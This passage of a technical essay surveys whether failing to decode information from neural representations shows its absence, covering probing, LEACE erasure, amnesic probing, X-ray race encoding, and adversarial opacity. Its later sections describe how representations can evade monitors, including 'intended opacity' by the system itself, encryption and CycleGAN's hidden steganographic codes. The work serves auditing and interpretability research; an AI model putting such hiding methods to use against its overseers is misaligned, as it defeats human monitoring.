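In the simulations in *Excess Separability*, the method detected planted effects about 80 percent of the time at a strength of 1.5 on the paper's scale and every time at a strength of 3. It missed too many effects with strengths below about 1. The paper recommends reporting this lower limit with any negative result, since the method could easily have missed a weaker effect.

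*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) tested whether fifteen measurements of a partly trained network could pick out a network from another training run that would respond similarly to a change in training. The measurements seemed to improve the matches by 16.1 percent, but 30 percent of placebo tests improved them at least as much. Truong then planted signals of known strength, and the procedure detected them only when they were substantially stronger than the measured signal. The test can therefore rule out a strong effect of the planted kind, but it could have missed one as weak as the measured signal.

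A decoder may also find planted information more easily than information the network encoded itself. Bazzani and Mossing added 58 concepts to a model's activations at layer 12. Their original autoencoder, trained to read layer 24, recovered the concepts more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18. They point out that their newer version, which reads many layers, was bound to do well on this test because it could read layer 12 directly. A more realistic test puts the information into the network's input or training data and lets the network encode it, as in the secret-word experiments.

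The number of planted cases matters too. If a decoder finds the planted information in all 10 independent cases, its true detection rate could still be about 75 percent. We would need to see it succeed in 59 out of 59 to be 95 percent confident that the rate is above 95 percent.

A procedure can also miss an effect after passing a positive control, which is a test on something known to be present. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a study of people's physiological responses in which the controls worked and the main analysis found nothing. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The controls had shown that the equipment and analysis worked, but not that they could detect an effect as small as the one the study was looking for.

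In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) draws a suitably limited conclusion from a better-controlled failure. Sion tested whether a language model that chooses one of several paths also represents where the others would have led. A first probe identified the unchosen continuation in both examples of a pair only 2 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. The information might have been missing, or that probe might have been unable to read it.

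Sion then built pairs of examples that differed in which unchosen path continued, while keeping the model's choice and certain other clues identical. A decoder that relied only on those clues could not average more than 50 percent. The new procedure passed its positive controls but scored 52.1 percent, a difference from 50 that chance could easily explain. Sion concludes that this procedure did not find the information, but not that the model lacked it.

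Sion's study also shows that the false-alarm rate needs checking. Sion originally planned to count how often the decoder got both examples in a pair right, and took 25 percent as the chance score. But the right answers within a pair always differ, so a decoder that guesses at random but always gives two different answers gets both right half the time. Simulations revealed the problem before the main test, and Sion changed the measure.

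### Decoders that fail for different reasons

Several failures are stronger evidence of absence than one, provided the decoders do not all miss the same things. Suppose each decoder has a detection rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and their errors are independent. Starting from even odds, the chance that the information is present falls with each failure:

| Decoders that found nothing | Chance of presence |
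|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 7% |

If the decoders always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 34 percent no matter how many we train. The Othello experiment was close to this. Linear probes for black and white failed at all eight layers for the same reason, so the eight failures were hardly better evidence than one.

The decoders in a useful set therefore differ in more than their random starting weights. The set might include a linear probe, a multilayer network that receives the entire representation, and a decoder that reconstructs the input so that another program can search it for the information. At least one decoder should use different labels for the same facts, as Nanda and colleagues did. Researchers can then plant information to test whether the decoders miss different cases.

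### Erasing a concept

Researchers can also try to remove information from a representation and prove that it is gone, instead of relying on a decoder's failure to find it. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that does this for linear decoders. The method relies on a theorem that linear decoders can achieve no lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. The theorem covers convex loss functions, including the log loss used to define usable information.

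One direction of the proof is short. Let *s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* be a linear decoder's score, and let μ be the average representation, which by assumption is the same for every value *z* of the concept. For a convex loss ℓ, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score:

E[ℓ(*s*(X), *z*) | Z = *z*] ≥ ℓ(*w*·μ + *b*, *z*).

The right-hand side is the loss of a decoder that always outputs the constant *w*·μ + *b*. So for every linear decoder, some constant guess does at least as well.

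LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible. If W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, and P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, the formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − W<sup>+</sup>PW(*x* − μ),

where W<sup>+</sup> reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction. In a test on BERT's representations of short biographies, linear classifiers could no longer predict the person's gender better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

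The guarantee covers only linear decoders. In the earlier example of two coin tosses *a* and *b*, the average of the pair is (½, ½) whether *a* XOR *b* is 0 or 1, so LEACE would leave the representation unchanged, and a small nonlinear network could still recover the XOR perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in which a curved boundary separates two groups after LEACE.

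Even for linear decoders, the guarantee depends on the measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when both groups have the same average. Suppose every member of one group scores 0, while in the other group nine out of ten members score 1 and the rest score −9. Both groups average 0, so the theorem applies. But a randomly chosen member of the second group scores higher than one from the first 90 percent of the time. If the groups are equally large, a cut-off of ½ classifies 95 percent of people correctly.

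Erasure can still show what linear probes have missed. If a nonlinear decoder succeeds after LEACE, it must be using something beyond the difference between the groups' averages. Hiding the information from every possible decoder is much harder. The method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* aims to make the groups' representations match exactly, so that no decoder can tell them apart. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that protecting against general nonlinear decoders is impractical without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

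### Keeping the information out

Drexler has a stronger argument for absence that needs no decoder. Information that never enters a system, in training or in use, cannot be in its internal state. If Z is the information, D is the training data and X is the current input, the network computes its representation R from D and X, along with random numbers that have nothing to do with Z. By the data-processing inequality,

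I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; D, X).

If the training data and the input together contain no information about Z, the representation contains none either, so no decoder can extract any, however the representation's numbers are arranged.

The argument works best for facts that nobody could work out from first principles. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes starting with an AI system that can learn but knows very little, and then controlling what it receives, which he calls "knowledge metering". A system that has never received any words can't guess the vocabulary of English or Chinese, but a capable system could derive a mathematical theorem that nobody had taught it.

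Inference from related data is the main limit on what a decoder's failure shows. Drexler accepts that inference can blur the boundaries of what a system knows, but argues that it can't extend them indefinitely. Knowing physics but no language, for example, would not be enough to reconstruct a Wikipedia article. In his 2015 report, he is more cautious about everyday knowledge, writing that the extent of inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

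Suppose a developer deletes city names from everything a component receives, but leaves street names, local weather and the times when people write. If these clues narrow a user's location from 1,000 equally likely cities to 50, the component has received log<sub>2</sub>(1,000/50), or about 4.3 bits, of information about the city, even though a search of the inputs for city names would find nothing. The developer has to work out what a capable learner could infer from all the inputs together. This is another decoding problem, but usually an easier one, because people can read the text.

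If a model was trained on much of the web, its developer has no realistic way to show that general knowledge, such as the location of major cities, was absent from the training data. The developer has a more realistic chance of showing that the model lacks a private fact about a particular user. If that fact was not in the training data, the developer needs to check only what the model receives during use, including any stored notes or results from other systems.

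Restricting the inputs also makes a decoder's failure more informative, because it lowers the prior probability that the information is present. Suppose the restrictions leave a 5 percent chance that a component contains users' locations. If a decoder that detects such information 90 percent of the time when it is present finds nothing, the chance falls to about half a percent. If the chance had started at 50 percent, the same result would have lowered it to about 10 percent.

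## Whether the system uses what a decoder can read

A decoder can read information from a network that the network does not use. Whether information is present in a representation, whether a particular decoder can read it, and whether the system uses it are separate questions. The system uses the information if changing it in the representation changes what the system does.

A property can be readable from the digit network's representation even if the last layer doesn't use it. Suppose the representation *h* has 500 activations, and the last layer computes ten scores, one for each digit, as W*h* + *b*. Adding a change *d* to the representation changes the scores by W*d*. Setting W*d* to zero gives ten linear equations in 500 unknowns, so the representation can change in at least 490 independent directions without affecting any score. If stroke thickness varies along one of these directions,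 a linear probe can read it perfectly, but changing it in that direction would never change the network's answer.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have long had a version of this dispute. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) examines what it calls the decoder's dictum, the inference that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Machine-learning researchers call any list of activations a representation, but in this paper an internal state represents something only if it carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

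They first lay out the argument for the dictum. Successful decoding shows that neural activity carries information about, say, what a person is looking at. If the brain stores this information in patterns across many neurons, other neurons must be able to read it. Many neuroscientists think neurons do this roughly by adding up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can read a property from a brain area, a neuron that receives the area's signals could probably read it too. Some researchers even define a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of neural activity recovers it.

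Researchers have also used decoding to find information that older methods missed. Those methods averaged activity across each region, which led researchers to treat one small area as the brain's face-processing module. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues excluded that area and still decoded faces from the surrounding tissue.

Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear classifiers are biologically plausible, but they argue the dictum is false. A linear classifier will use any difference between two sets of patterns, whether or not the brain does. Even for the 2005 orientation experiments, researchers disagree about what the classifier picked up. It may have been the uneven way voxels sample neurons, a large-scale bias in the brain's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the picture. The primary visual cortex does represent orientation, but the classifier may have relied on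 something else.

Motion is a clearer case. Most neurons in an area called MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. Yet classifiers decode motion better from scans of the primary visual cortex, with 86 percent accuracy in one study compared with 65 percent for MT+. Restricting the dictum to the areas where decoding works best therefore doesn't help. Nor does poor decoding show that an area lacks the information. In some parts of the macaque brain, scans did not reveal which face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons showed that those areas strongly represent it.

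A more promising defence connects decoding to behaviour. In one experiment where people had to tell shapes apart, a classifier could read the shape category from the lateral occipital cortex when they answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. Decoding from earlier visual areas showed no such difference. This suggests that the information in the lateral occipital cortex guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence valuable but insufficient, because an area's activity can predict behaviour even if later areas must convert its information into another form before the brain can use it.

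As a remedy, Ritchie and colleagues propose requiring a psychological model that predicts behaviour from how neural patterns are arranged. For example, one standard model predicts that people categorise an object faster the further it lies from the boundary between two categories. Carlson and Ritchie measured distances from a classifier's boundary in brain activity and found that reaction times followed this pattern. Ritchie and colleagues consider results like this promising but say they do not settle what the brain represents.

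Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, are less hopeful. They distinguish a strong sense of "represent", in which a state's content explains what the system does, from a weak sense, in which the state merely varies with the thing it stands for. They see problems with using decoding as evidence for either kind of representation, partly because some other property could always fit the same data.

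These objections do not refute Drexler's claim about success, because that claim is only about what a representation contains. They apply when someone uses a decoder to explain a system's behaviour.

### Testing for use in an artificial network

Researchers can rarely change one piece of information in a human brain without changing anything else, but they can edit any activation in an artificial network and run the rest of the network again. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this ability to turn three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests.

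| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property well on fresh inputs |
| Use | The system uses that information for its task | Make the probes less certain about the property, and the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property | Move the probes' predictions towards the truth, and the output gets better |

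The third criterion is needed because representations are supposed to explain mistakes as well as successes. Suppose a language model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher edits the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, the model should then rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

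Harding states the conditions for these edits exactly. Let *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*) be the probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of property Z, and let *a*(*h*) be the edited activation. An edit that reduces information about Z must increase the entropy of the probe's prediction:

H(*g*<sub>Z</sub>(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*)).

An edit that corrects a mistake must bring the prediction closer to the true probabilities *p*<sub>Z</sub>:

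D(*p*<sub>Z</sub> ‖ *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*a*(*h*))) < D(*p*<sub>Z</sub> ‖ *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*)).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Both kinds of edit must also leave every other property Y alone:

D(*g*<sub>Y</sub>(*h*) ‖ *g*<sub>Y</sub>(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0.

Without this last condition, the test can give a false positive. For example, in the sentence "The man with the children waves at us", an edit meant to remove the information that "man" is singular might also scramble the model's analysis of the sentence. The model would then choose the wrong verb form, but this error would not show that it had used the information about number.

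The conditions are supposed to hold for every probe that could plausibly approximate how the later layers read the activation. Nobody can check every such probe or list every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and treating representation as a matter of degree.

Harding's test also detects use only when outputs get worse. This suits an explanation of how a system succeeds, but it is too narrow for an audit. A system that relies on a misleading cue might do better without it, so the test would not detect that reliance.

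### Readable properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks retain properties that could not have helped them with their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one training set, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. They made similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

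They then trained probes to read the supposedly useless property from each network. The table gives results for one design, which averages its activations over the words of a sentence. Guessing would be right half the time. Some networks started with word vectors already trained on other text, and others with random ones.

| Property | Trained vectors, property varied | Trained vectors, property constant | Random vectors, property varied | Random vectors, property constant |
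|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant in training made almost no difference to how well a probe could read it. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but even networks that started with random vectors retained some.

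A simpler experiment used strings of the letters a, b and c. The network's task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy far above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less reliably, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

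These experiments show that a good probe score for a property is no evidence that the task requires it. They leave open whether the networks used it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences, for example, could still respond differently to one in the present tense. Finding out requires changing the information inside the network.

### Removing a property and watching the behaviour

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. Their method, amnesic probing, removes a property from the representation and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. They used an erasure method that predates LEACE:

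1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representation.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until a classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer.

Removing directions can hurt the model's performance even if they have nothing to do with the property, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives their results at BERT's last layer. The model's input included the word it had to predict, and it was right about 94 percent of the time before any removal.

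| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
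| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, but removing that information did no harm. Removing basic part-of-speech information lowered BERT's score by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five. BERT's mistakes were also the kind one would expect after losing part-of-speech information. In some sentences, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

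Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but their evidence is weak. BERT's representation has only 768 directions, and removing 738 of them at random did almost as much damage as removing the ones that carried grammatical relations. When the model had to guess a hidden word, its accuracy was 4.7 percent after either removal.

The effect of removing phrase boundaries depends on the layer. With the word hidden, removing information about where a phrase ends lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while random removal lowered it to 57.3 percent. Removing the same information from a middle layer lowered accuracy more. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and then carry them to the end of the network without using them further.

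The method removes only what a linear classifier can find. This limit is reasonable at the last layer, where BERT computes its word scores linearly. When information is removed from an earlier layer, later layers can rebuild it. After the researchers removed information about basic part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it. If behaviour stays the same after an early removal, the network may have used a copy of the information that the removal missed.

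Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. This claim is too strong for linear probes. In the earlier example with two coin tosses, a linear probe for *a* XOR *b* does no better than chance, but a later layer with a nonlinear step could compute and use it.

Removing information can also leave the network in a state that no real input would produce. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) modifies the encoded information instead of deleting it. Researchers can then check whether the behaviour changes in the direction expected from the new value, which is more informative than finding that performance got worse.

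### A network that counts objects

In the experiments so far, information was readable but unused. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found activations that affected the answer even though probes could read little from them. They trained a vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. Each token in this network is the list of activations for one patch of the picture, except for an extra token, CLS, which gathers information from the others and provides the answer.

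To find out which tokens mattered, Huang and Chang used activation patching:

1. Run the network on a picture with two objects, A and B, and store its activations.
2. Remove B from the picture and run the network again.
3. During this second run, replace one token at one layer with the stored version.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the answer changes from one to two.

They also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. The table compares the two methods.

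| Layers | Token for an object: probe | Token for an object: patching | CLS: probe | CLS: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Adding B's token changes the answer | Low accuracy | No effect |
| Middle | Accuracy rising but still limited | Replacing A's token changes the answer | Above 90% | No effect |
| Final | Above 90% | No effect | High accuracy | Changes the answer |

The result for A in the middle layers is the most surprising. Replacing A's token with the one from the other run changed the answer to two, even though A is in both pictures. A's token must therefore have carried something about the rest of the picture.

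In the middle layers, someone relying on probes would have looked for the count in the CLS token and overlooked the object tokens. Huang and Chang suggest that the network is still copying information from the object tokens into CLS at this stage, so a change to CLS does not last. By the final layers, the copying is over, and the count still recorded in the object tokens no longer affects the answer.

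Both halves of the result call for caution. The probes had about 750 training pictures for 768 activations, so better-trained ones might have read more from the middle layers. Some of the information there does seem incomplete, though. Restoring tokens from a picture with four objects to a run with one raised the answer to two or three, but never to four. In the final layers, patching one token can have no effect because many others carry the same information. After the last layer, the object tokens cannot matter, because a standard vision transformer computes its answer from CLS alone. The experiments also covered only one network and 20 pairs of artificial pictures.

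### Race in chest X-rays

Whether a network uses the information a decoder can read from it matters in medicine. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can predict a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. This raises the concern that a network trained to detect disease could also learn to detect race and use it in its diagnoses.

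Gichoya and colleagues tested for this by freezing a disease detector, replacing its last layer and training the new layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and they concluded that such detectors risk relying on race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, reply that the test can't establish whether a detector uses race. Suppose a detector's last representation has two activations, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. The disease score is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, and race can be read from *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. A new last layer could then predict race perfectly. But raising *x*<sub>1</sub> and lowering *x*<sub>2</sub> by the same amount changes the apparent race without changing the disease score. In another detector, the disease score and the race score might both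 depend on the same sum. The test would succeed for both detectors, but changing the apparent race would change the disease score only in the second.

Glocker and colleagues therefore looked at the detectors' errors, using over 300,000 X-rays from two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. One output was "no finding", which makes a sick patient appear healthy when it is wrong. They set the threshold so that 20 percent of all patients with a finding were wrongly labelled "no finding". Among Black patients with a finding, the rate was 23 percent in CheXpert and 25 percent in MIMIC-CXR.

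Most of this gap, which looks like evidence that the detectors used race, came from the make-up of the test set. The groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was. When the researchers resampled the test pictures to even out these differences, the rates for Black patients fell to 20 and 21 percent. A gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In CheXpert, after resampling, the detector caught 72 percent of cases among Black patients and 78 percent among White patients.

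Neither result shows whether the detectors used race. A detector can make more errors for one group without using race, for example if the disease looks different in older patients and the groups differ in age. It could also use race in ways that cancel out in the average error rates.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a system uses what a probe can read, using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The researchers took representations from six frozen image models, subtracted whatever a linear regression could predict from a given characteristic, and retrained linear classifiers to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia. The table shows, in AUROC, how well a probe could read three characteristics and how much detection worsened after the subtraction.

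| Characteristic | Probe's AUROC | Average loss in detecting findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to decode and by far the most useful. Across 24 characteristics, the strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the patients' records was the best predictor of the loss, explaining about half of its variation.

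Removing race also did little for fairness. The AUROC gap between the racial groups with the best and worst detection averaged 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 after it. An earlier paper, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reports that models for X-rays, eye scans and skin pictures all encode characteristics such as age and sex, and concludes that this encoding leads to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests for this connection by measuring whether models that encode a characteristic more strongly are also less fair. Kim and colleagues found no such pattern with their own measure. The model with the smallest racial gap was one of the two whose classifiers lost most when race was removed, although all the losses were tiny.

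Kim and colleagues' test covers only linear use of race, although a nonlinear version of the removal also left sex and race among the least important characteristics. Kim and colleagues also retrained the classifiers after each removal, so the test shows only that the classifiers did not need race. A detector already in use in a hospital could still rely on race if race and some medical sign were equally good clues during its training. To rule this out, one would have to edit the apparent race inside that detector, without retraining it, and see whether its diagnoses change.

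It is also uncertain what a race decoder reads. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasounds, and these predictions generalized between hospitals. Predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups, so an edit intended to change race inside a network may instead change one of those characteristics.

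### When presence is enough

Whether a system uses information matters for explaining what it does, predicting what it would do in other circumstances, and deciding what to change. If a hospital removed race from its detector's representations because a probe could read it, the information it removed might have had little to do with the detector's unequal errors.

Information in a representation can compromise privacy even if the system never uses it. If the hospital shares its stored representations with another company, that company can train its own decoder to extract the information. Kim and colleagues' removal would not have protected the patients, because a nonlinear decoder could still read race from the altered representations with an AUROC of 0.91 and sex with 0.97. The risk is not limited to images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that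 models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

The presence of information also matters when one component passes its representation to another. Ravichander and colleagues recommend probing in this case, because the receiving component may use information that the first ignored. The same applies to the services Drexler describes. If a delivery-planning service passes on a representation that contains customers' health conditions, a monitor should report the health information even if the service has never used it.

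A test of whether a system uses information covers only the system and inputs tested. Further training can teach a network to use information that it previously carried without using. A network may also use a fact only in rare situations. Even if editing a customer's apparent location changes nothing in a thousand ordinary conversations, the system might still use the location when the customer asks for the nearest pharmacy.

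## What "not adversarially opaque" excludes

Drexler excludes adversarially opaque representations from his proposal, but he does not define the term. The exclusion matters most for his claim about failure, because if something has made a representation hard to decode, decoders may fail on it whether or not it contains the information.

Unreadable numbers look much alike whatever made them unreadable, so a definition has to refer to how the representation came about. A workable one is that a representation is adversarially opaque to a set of decoders if the process that produced it favoured codes those decoders read badly over equally useful codes they would have read well. There are three grades of opacity:

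- By-product opacity: training rewards only performance at the task, and nothing depends on whether anyone can decode the result. The Othello network recorded discs as "mine" and "yours" because that suited its task. The linear probes for black and white that failed on it had played no part in its training.
- Rewarded opacity: nobody wants an unreadable code, but the training objective happens to favour one.
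- Intended opacity: a designer, an attacker or the system itself aims to stop others from reading the representation.

Drexler's proposal is meant for by-product opacity and clearly excludes intended opacity. Rewarded opacity involves no adversary in the ordinary sense, but it is safer to treat it as adversarial, because training can, without anyone noticing, make the representation harder to decode.

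### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is the extreme case of intended opacity. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version uses only the numbers 0 to 99 and starts again from 0 after 99. To encrypt 12 and 30, their owner adds a secret random number to each, say 57 and 81, which gives 69 and 11. Someone who sees only these results can add them to get 80 without learning anything about the original numbers. The owner then subtracts 57 and 81 from 80, which gives −58, and adds 100 to return to the range 0 to 99. The result is 42, which is 12 + 30.

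This version can only add. Full schemes, which date from Craig Gentry's work in 2009, can also multiply, and the two operations together can build very complex calculations. Lampinen and colleagues use these schemes to show that a representation's appearance can reveal very little about a computation. Each step produces a new encrypted state, and decrypting it gives exactly what the ordinary computation would have contained at that step.

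Suppose an image recogniser runs entirely on encrypted pictures and outputs an encrypted name for each. The key's owner decrypts the names and finds that 90 percent are right. Drexler's claim about success still holds. The key is the same for every picture, so the encrypted states must carry at least 8.5 bits about each picture for someone who has the key, as in the earlier calculation for a thousand names.

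The claim about failure breaks down. An auditor without the key trains a decoder on the same states and does no better than guessing. With unlimited time, the auditor could try every key, but to any practical decoder the states look like noise. In the terms used earlier, the usable information is practically zero. The decoder's detection rate then equals its false-alarm rate, and when *d* = *a*, Bayes' rule reduces to

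P(present | failure) = *p*.

The auditor learns nothing from this failure, and would learn nothing from further failures by other decoders. Planting a signal directly in the encrypted states could make a decoder look reliable when it isn't, so the auditor would have to plant the signal in the picture before encryption.

### Why ordinary training is unlikely to produce encryption

Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may hint at one of the practical constraints that push learned systems towards simpler formats. A network has a limited number of layers and weights, and any it used for encrypted arithmetic would not be available for recognising pictures. Ordinary training does not reward a network for encrypting its computations.

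Ordinary training also compares a network's output with plain, unencrypted labels. If the early layers encrypted the picture, the later layers would have to decrypt the answer, so the network's weights would have to contain a key. An auditor with a copy of the network would also have that key, and could use the later layers as a decoder. This argument covers only information that the network needs for its output, but training is even less likely to devote computation to encrypting information that the network carries without needing it.

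Separately trained networks often arrive at similar representations. Lampinen and colleagues think this may be because training favours certain simple formats, but the networks may also look alike only because they share the easy features that dominate comparisons between representations.

### Details hidden in a map

Training can favour a hidden code without going anywhere near encryption. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system that learns to translate between two kinds of picture. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Training has two aims. The outputs should look like real maps and real photographs, which two further networks judge. Translating a picture there and back should also return the original, so training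 minimises

‖G(F(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖F(G(*y*)) − *y*‖,

where *x* is a photograph and *y* is a map.

The two aims conflict, because many photographs fit the same map. A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so G should not be able to restore them, but it did. For example, one photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

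F had stored the missing details in tiny variations in brightness. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the map, patterns appeared in areas that had looked blank. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as noise of any strength could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to compress the image, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map did little harm, so most of the information was in differences between neighbouring pixels.

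The code was also spread out. The researchers edited a tree into a field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Each change extended far beyond the tree. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees, but adding one of the changes to a different map did not necessarily produce a tree.

Training favoured hiding the details because F's output had to look like a map and also let G restore the photograph. F could have dropped the details if only the first were required, or left them visible if only the second were. G also changed during training, so that smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the additional information, to reduce the incentive to hide it, and warn that other training objectives that chain networks together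 may have similar effects.

G acts as a decoder here, and its success correctly shows that the map contained the dots. Someone looking at the map would have concluded that it didn't. A monitor might also have missed the dots if it stored compressed copies of the maps to save space, or reduced each map to a few averages before training a decoder. A new decoder trained on exact copies might well have learned to read the signal, but Chu and colleagues did not test one.

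### Attributes that one classifier could no longer read

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) examined a training method meant to remove information. They trained an encoder to represent tweets so that a classifier could predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They also wanted the representations to reveal nothing about the author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and choice of words, so they largely reflected dialect.

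To remove an attribute *z*, the researchers trained a second classifier, the adversary, alongside the encoder *h*. The adversary minimised its own error in predicting the attribute,

L(adv(*h*(*x*)), *z*),

while the encoder and the main classifier *c* minimised

L(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) − L(adv(*h*(*x*)), *z*).

The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to chance, about 50 percent, and stayed there. Someone watching only this number would have concluded that the attribute was gone.

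Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier of the same design on the same data. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for encoders trained with and without an adversary.

| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
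| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the built-in adversary was right 49.0 percent of the time, while the fresh classifier was right 56.0 percent of the time on the same representations. A fresh classifier reached 59.7 percent on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. The information also remained in the representations of the training data, since fresh classifiers trained on nine tenths of that data and tested on the rest scored between 58 and 64 percent.

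One likely reason for the gap is that the adversary trained against an encoder that changed at every step, whereas the fresh classifier trained on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg also found that tweets fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. These words may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to lose their association with one group. In that case, some of the information had never been removed, rather than being re-encoded in a form the adversary couldn't detect. The results do not separate the two explanations, but in either case the adversary's failure was a misleading sign that the information was gone.

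Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. For sentiment and race, five adversaries lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8 percent, but two left it at 57.4 percent, higher than with one. With ten, the encoder could not learn the main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed an attribute completely. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that a separately trained classifier must check it.

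### Private codes in written descriptions

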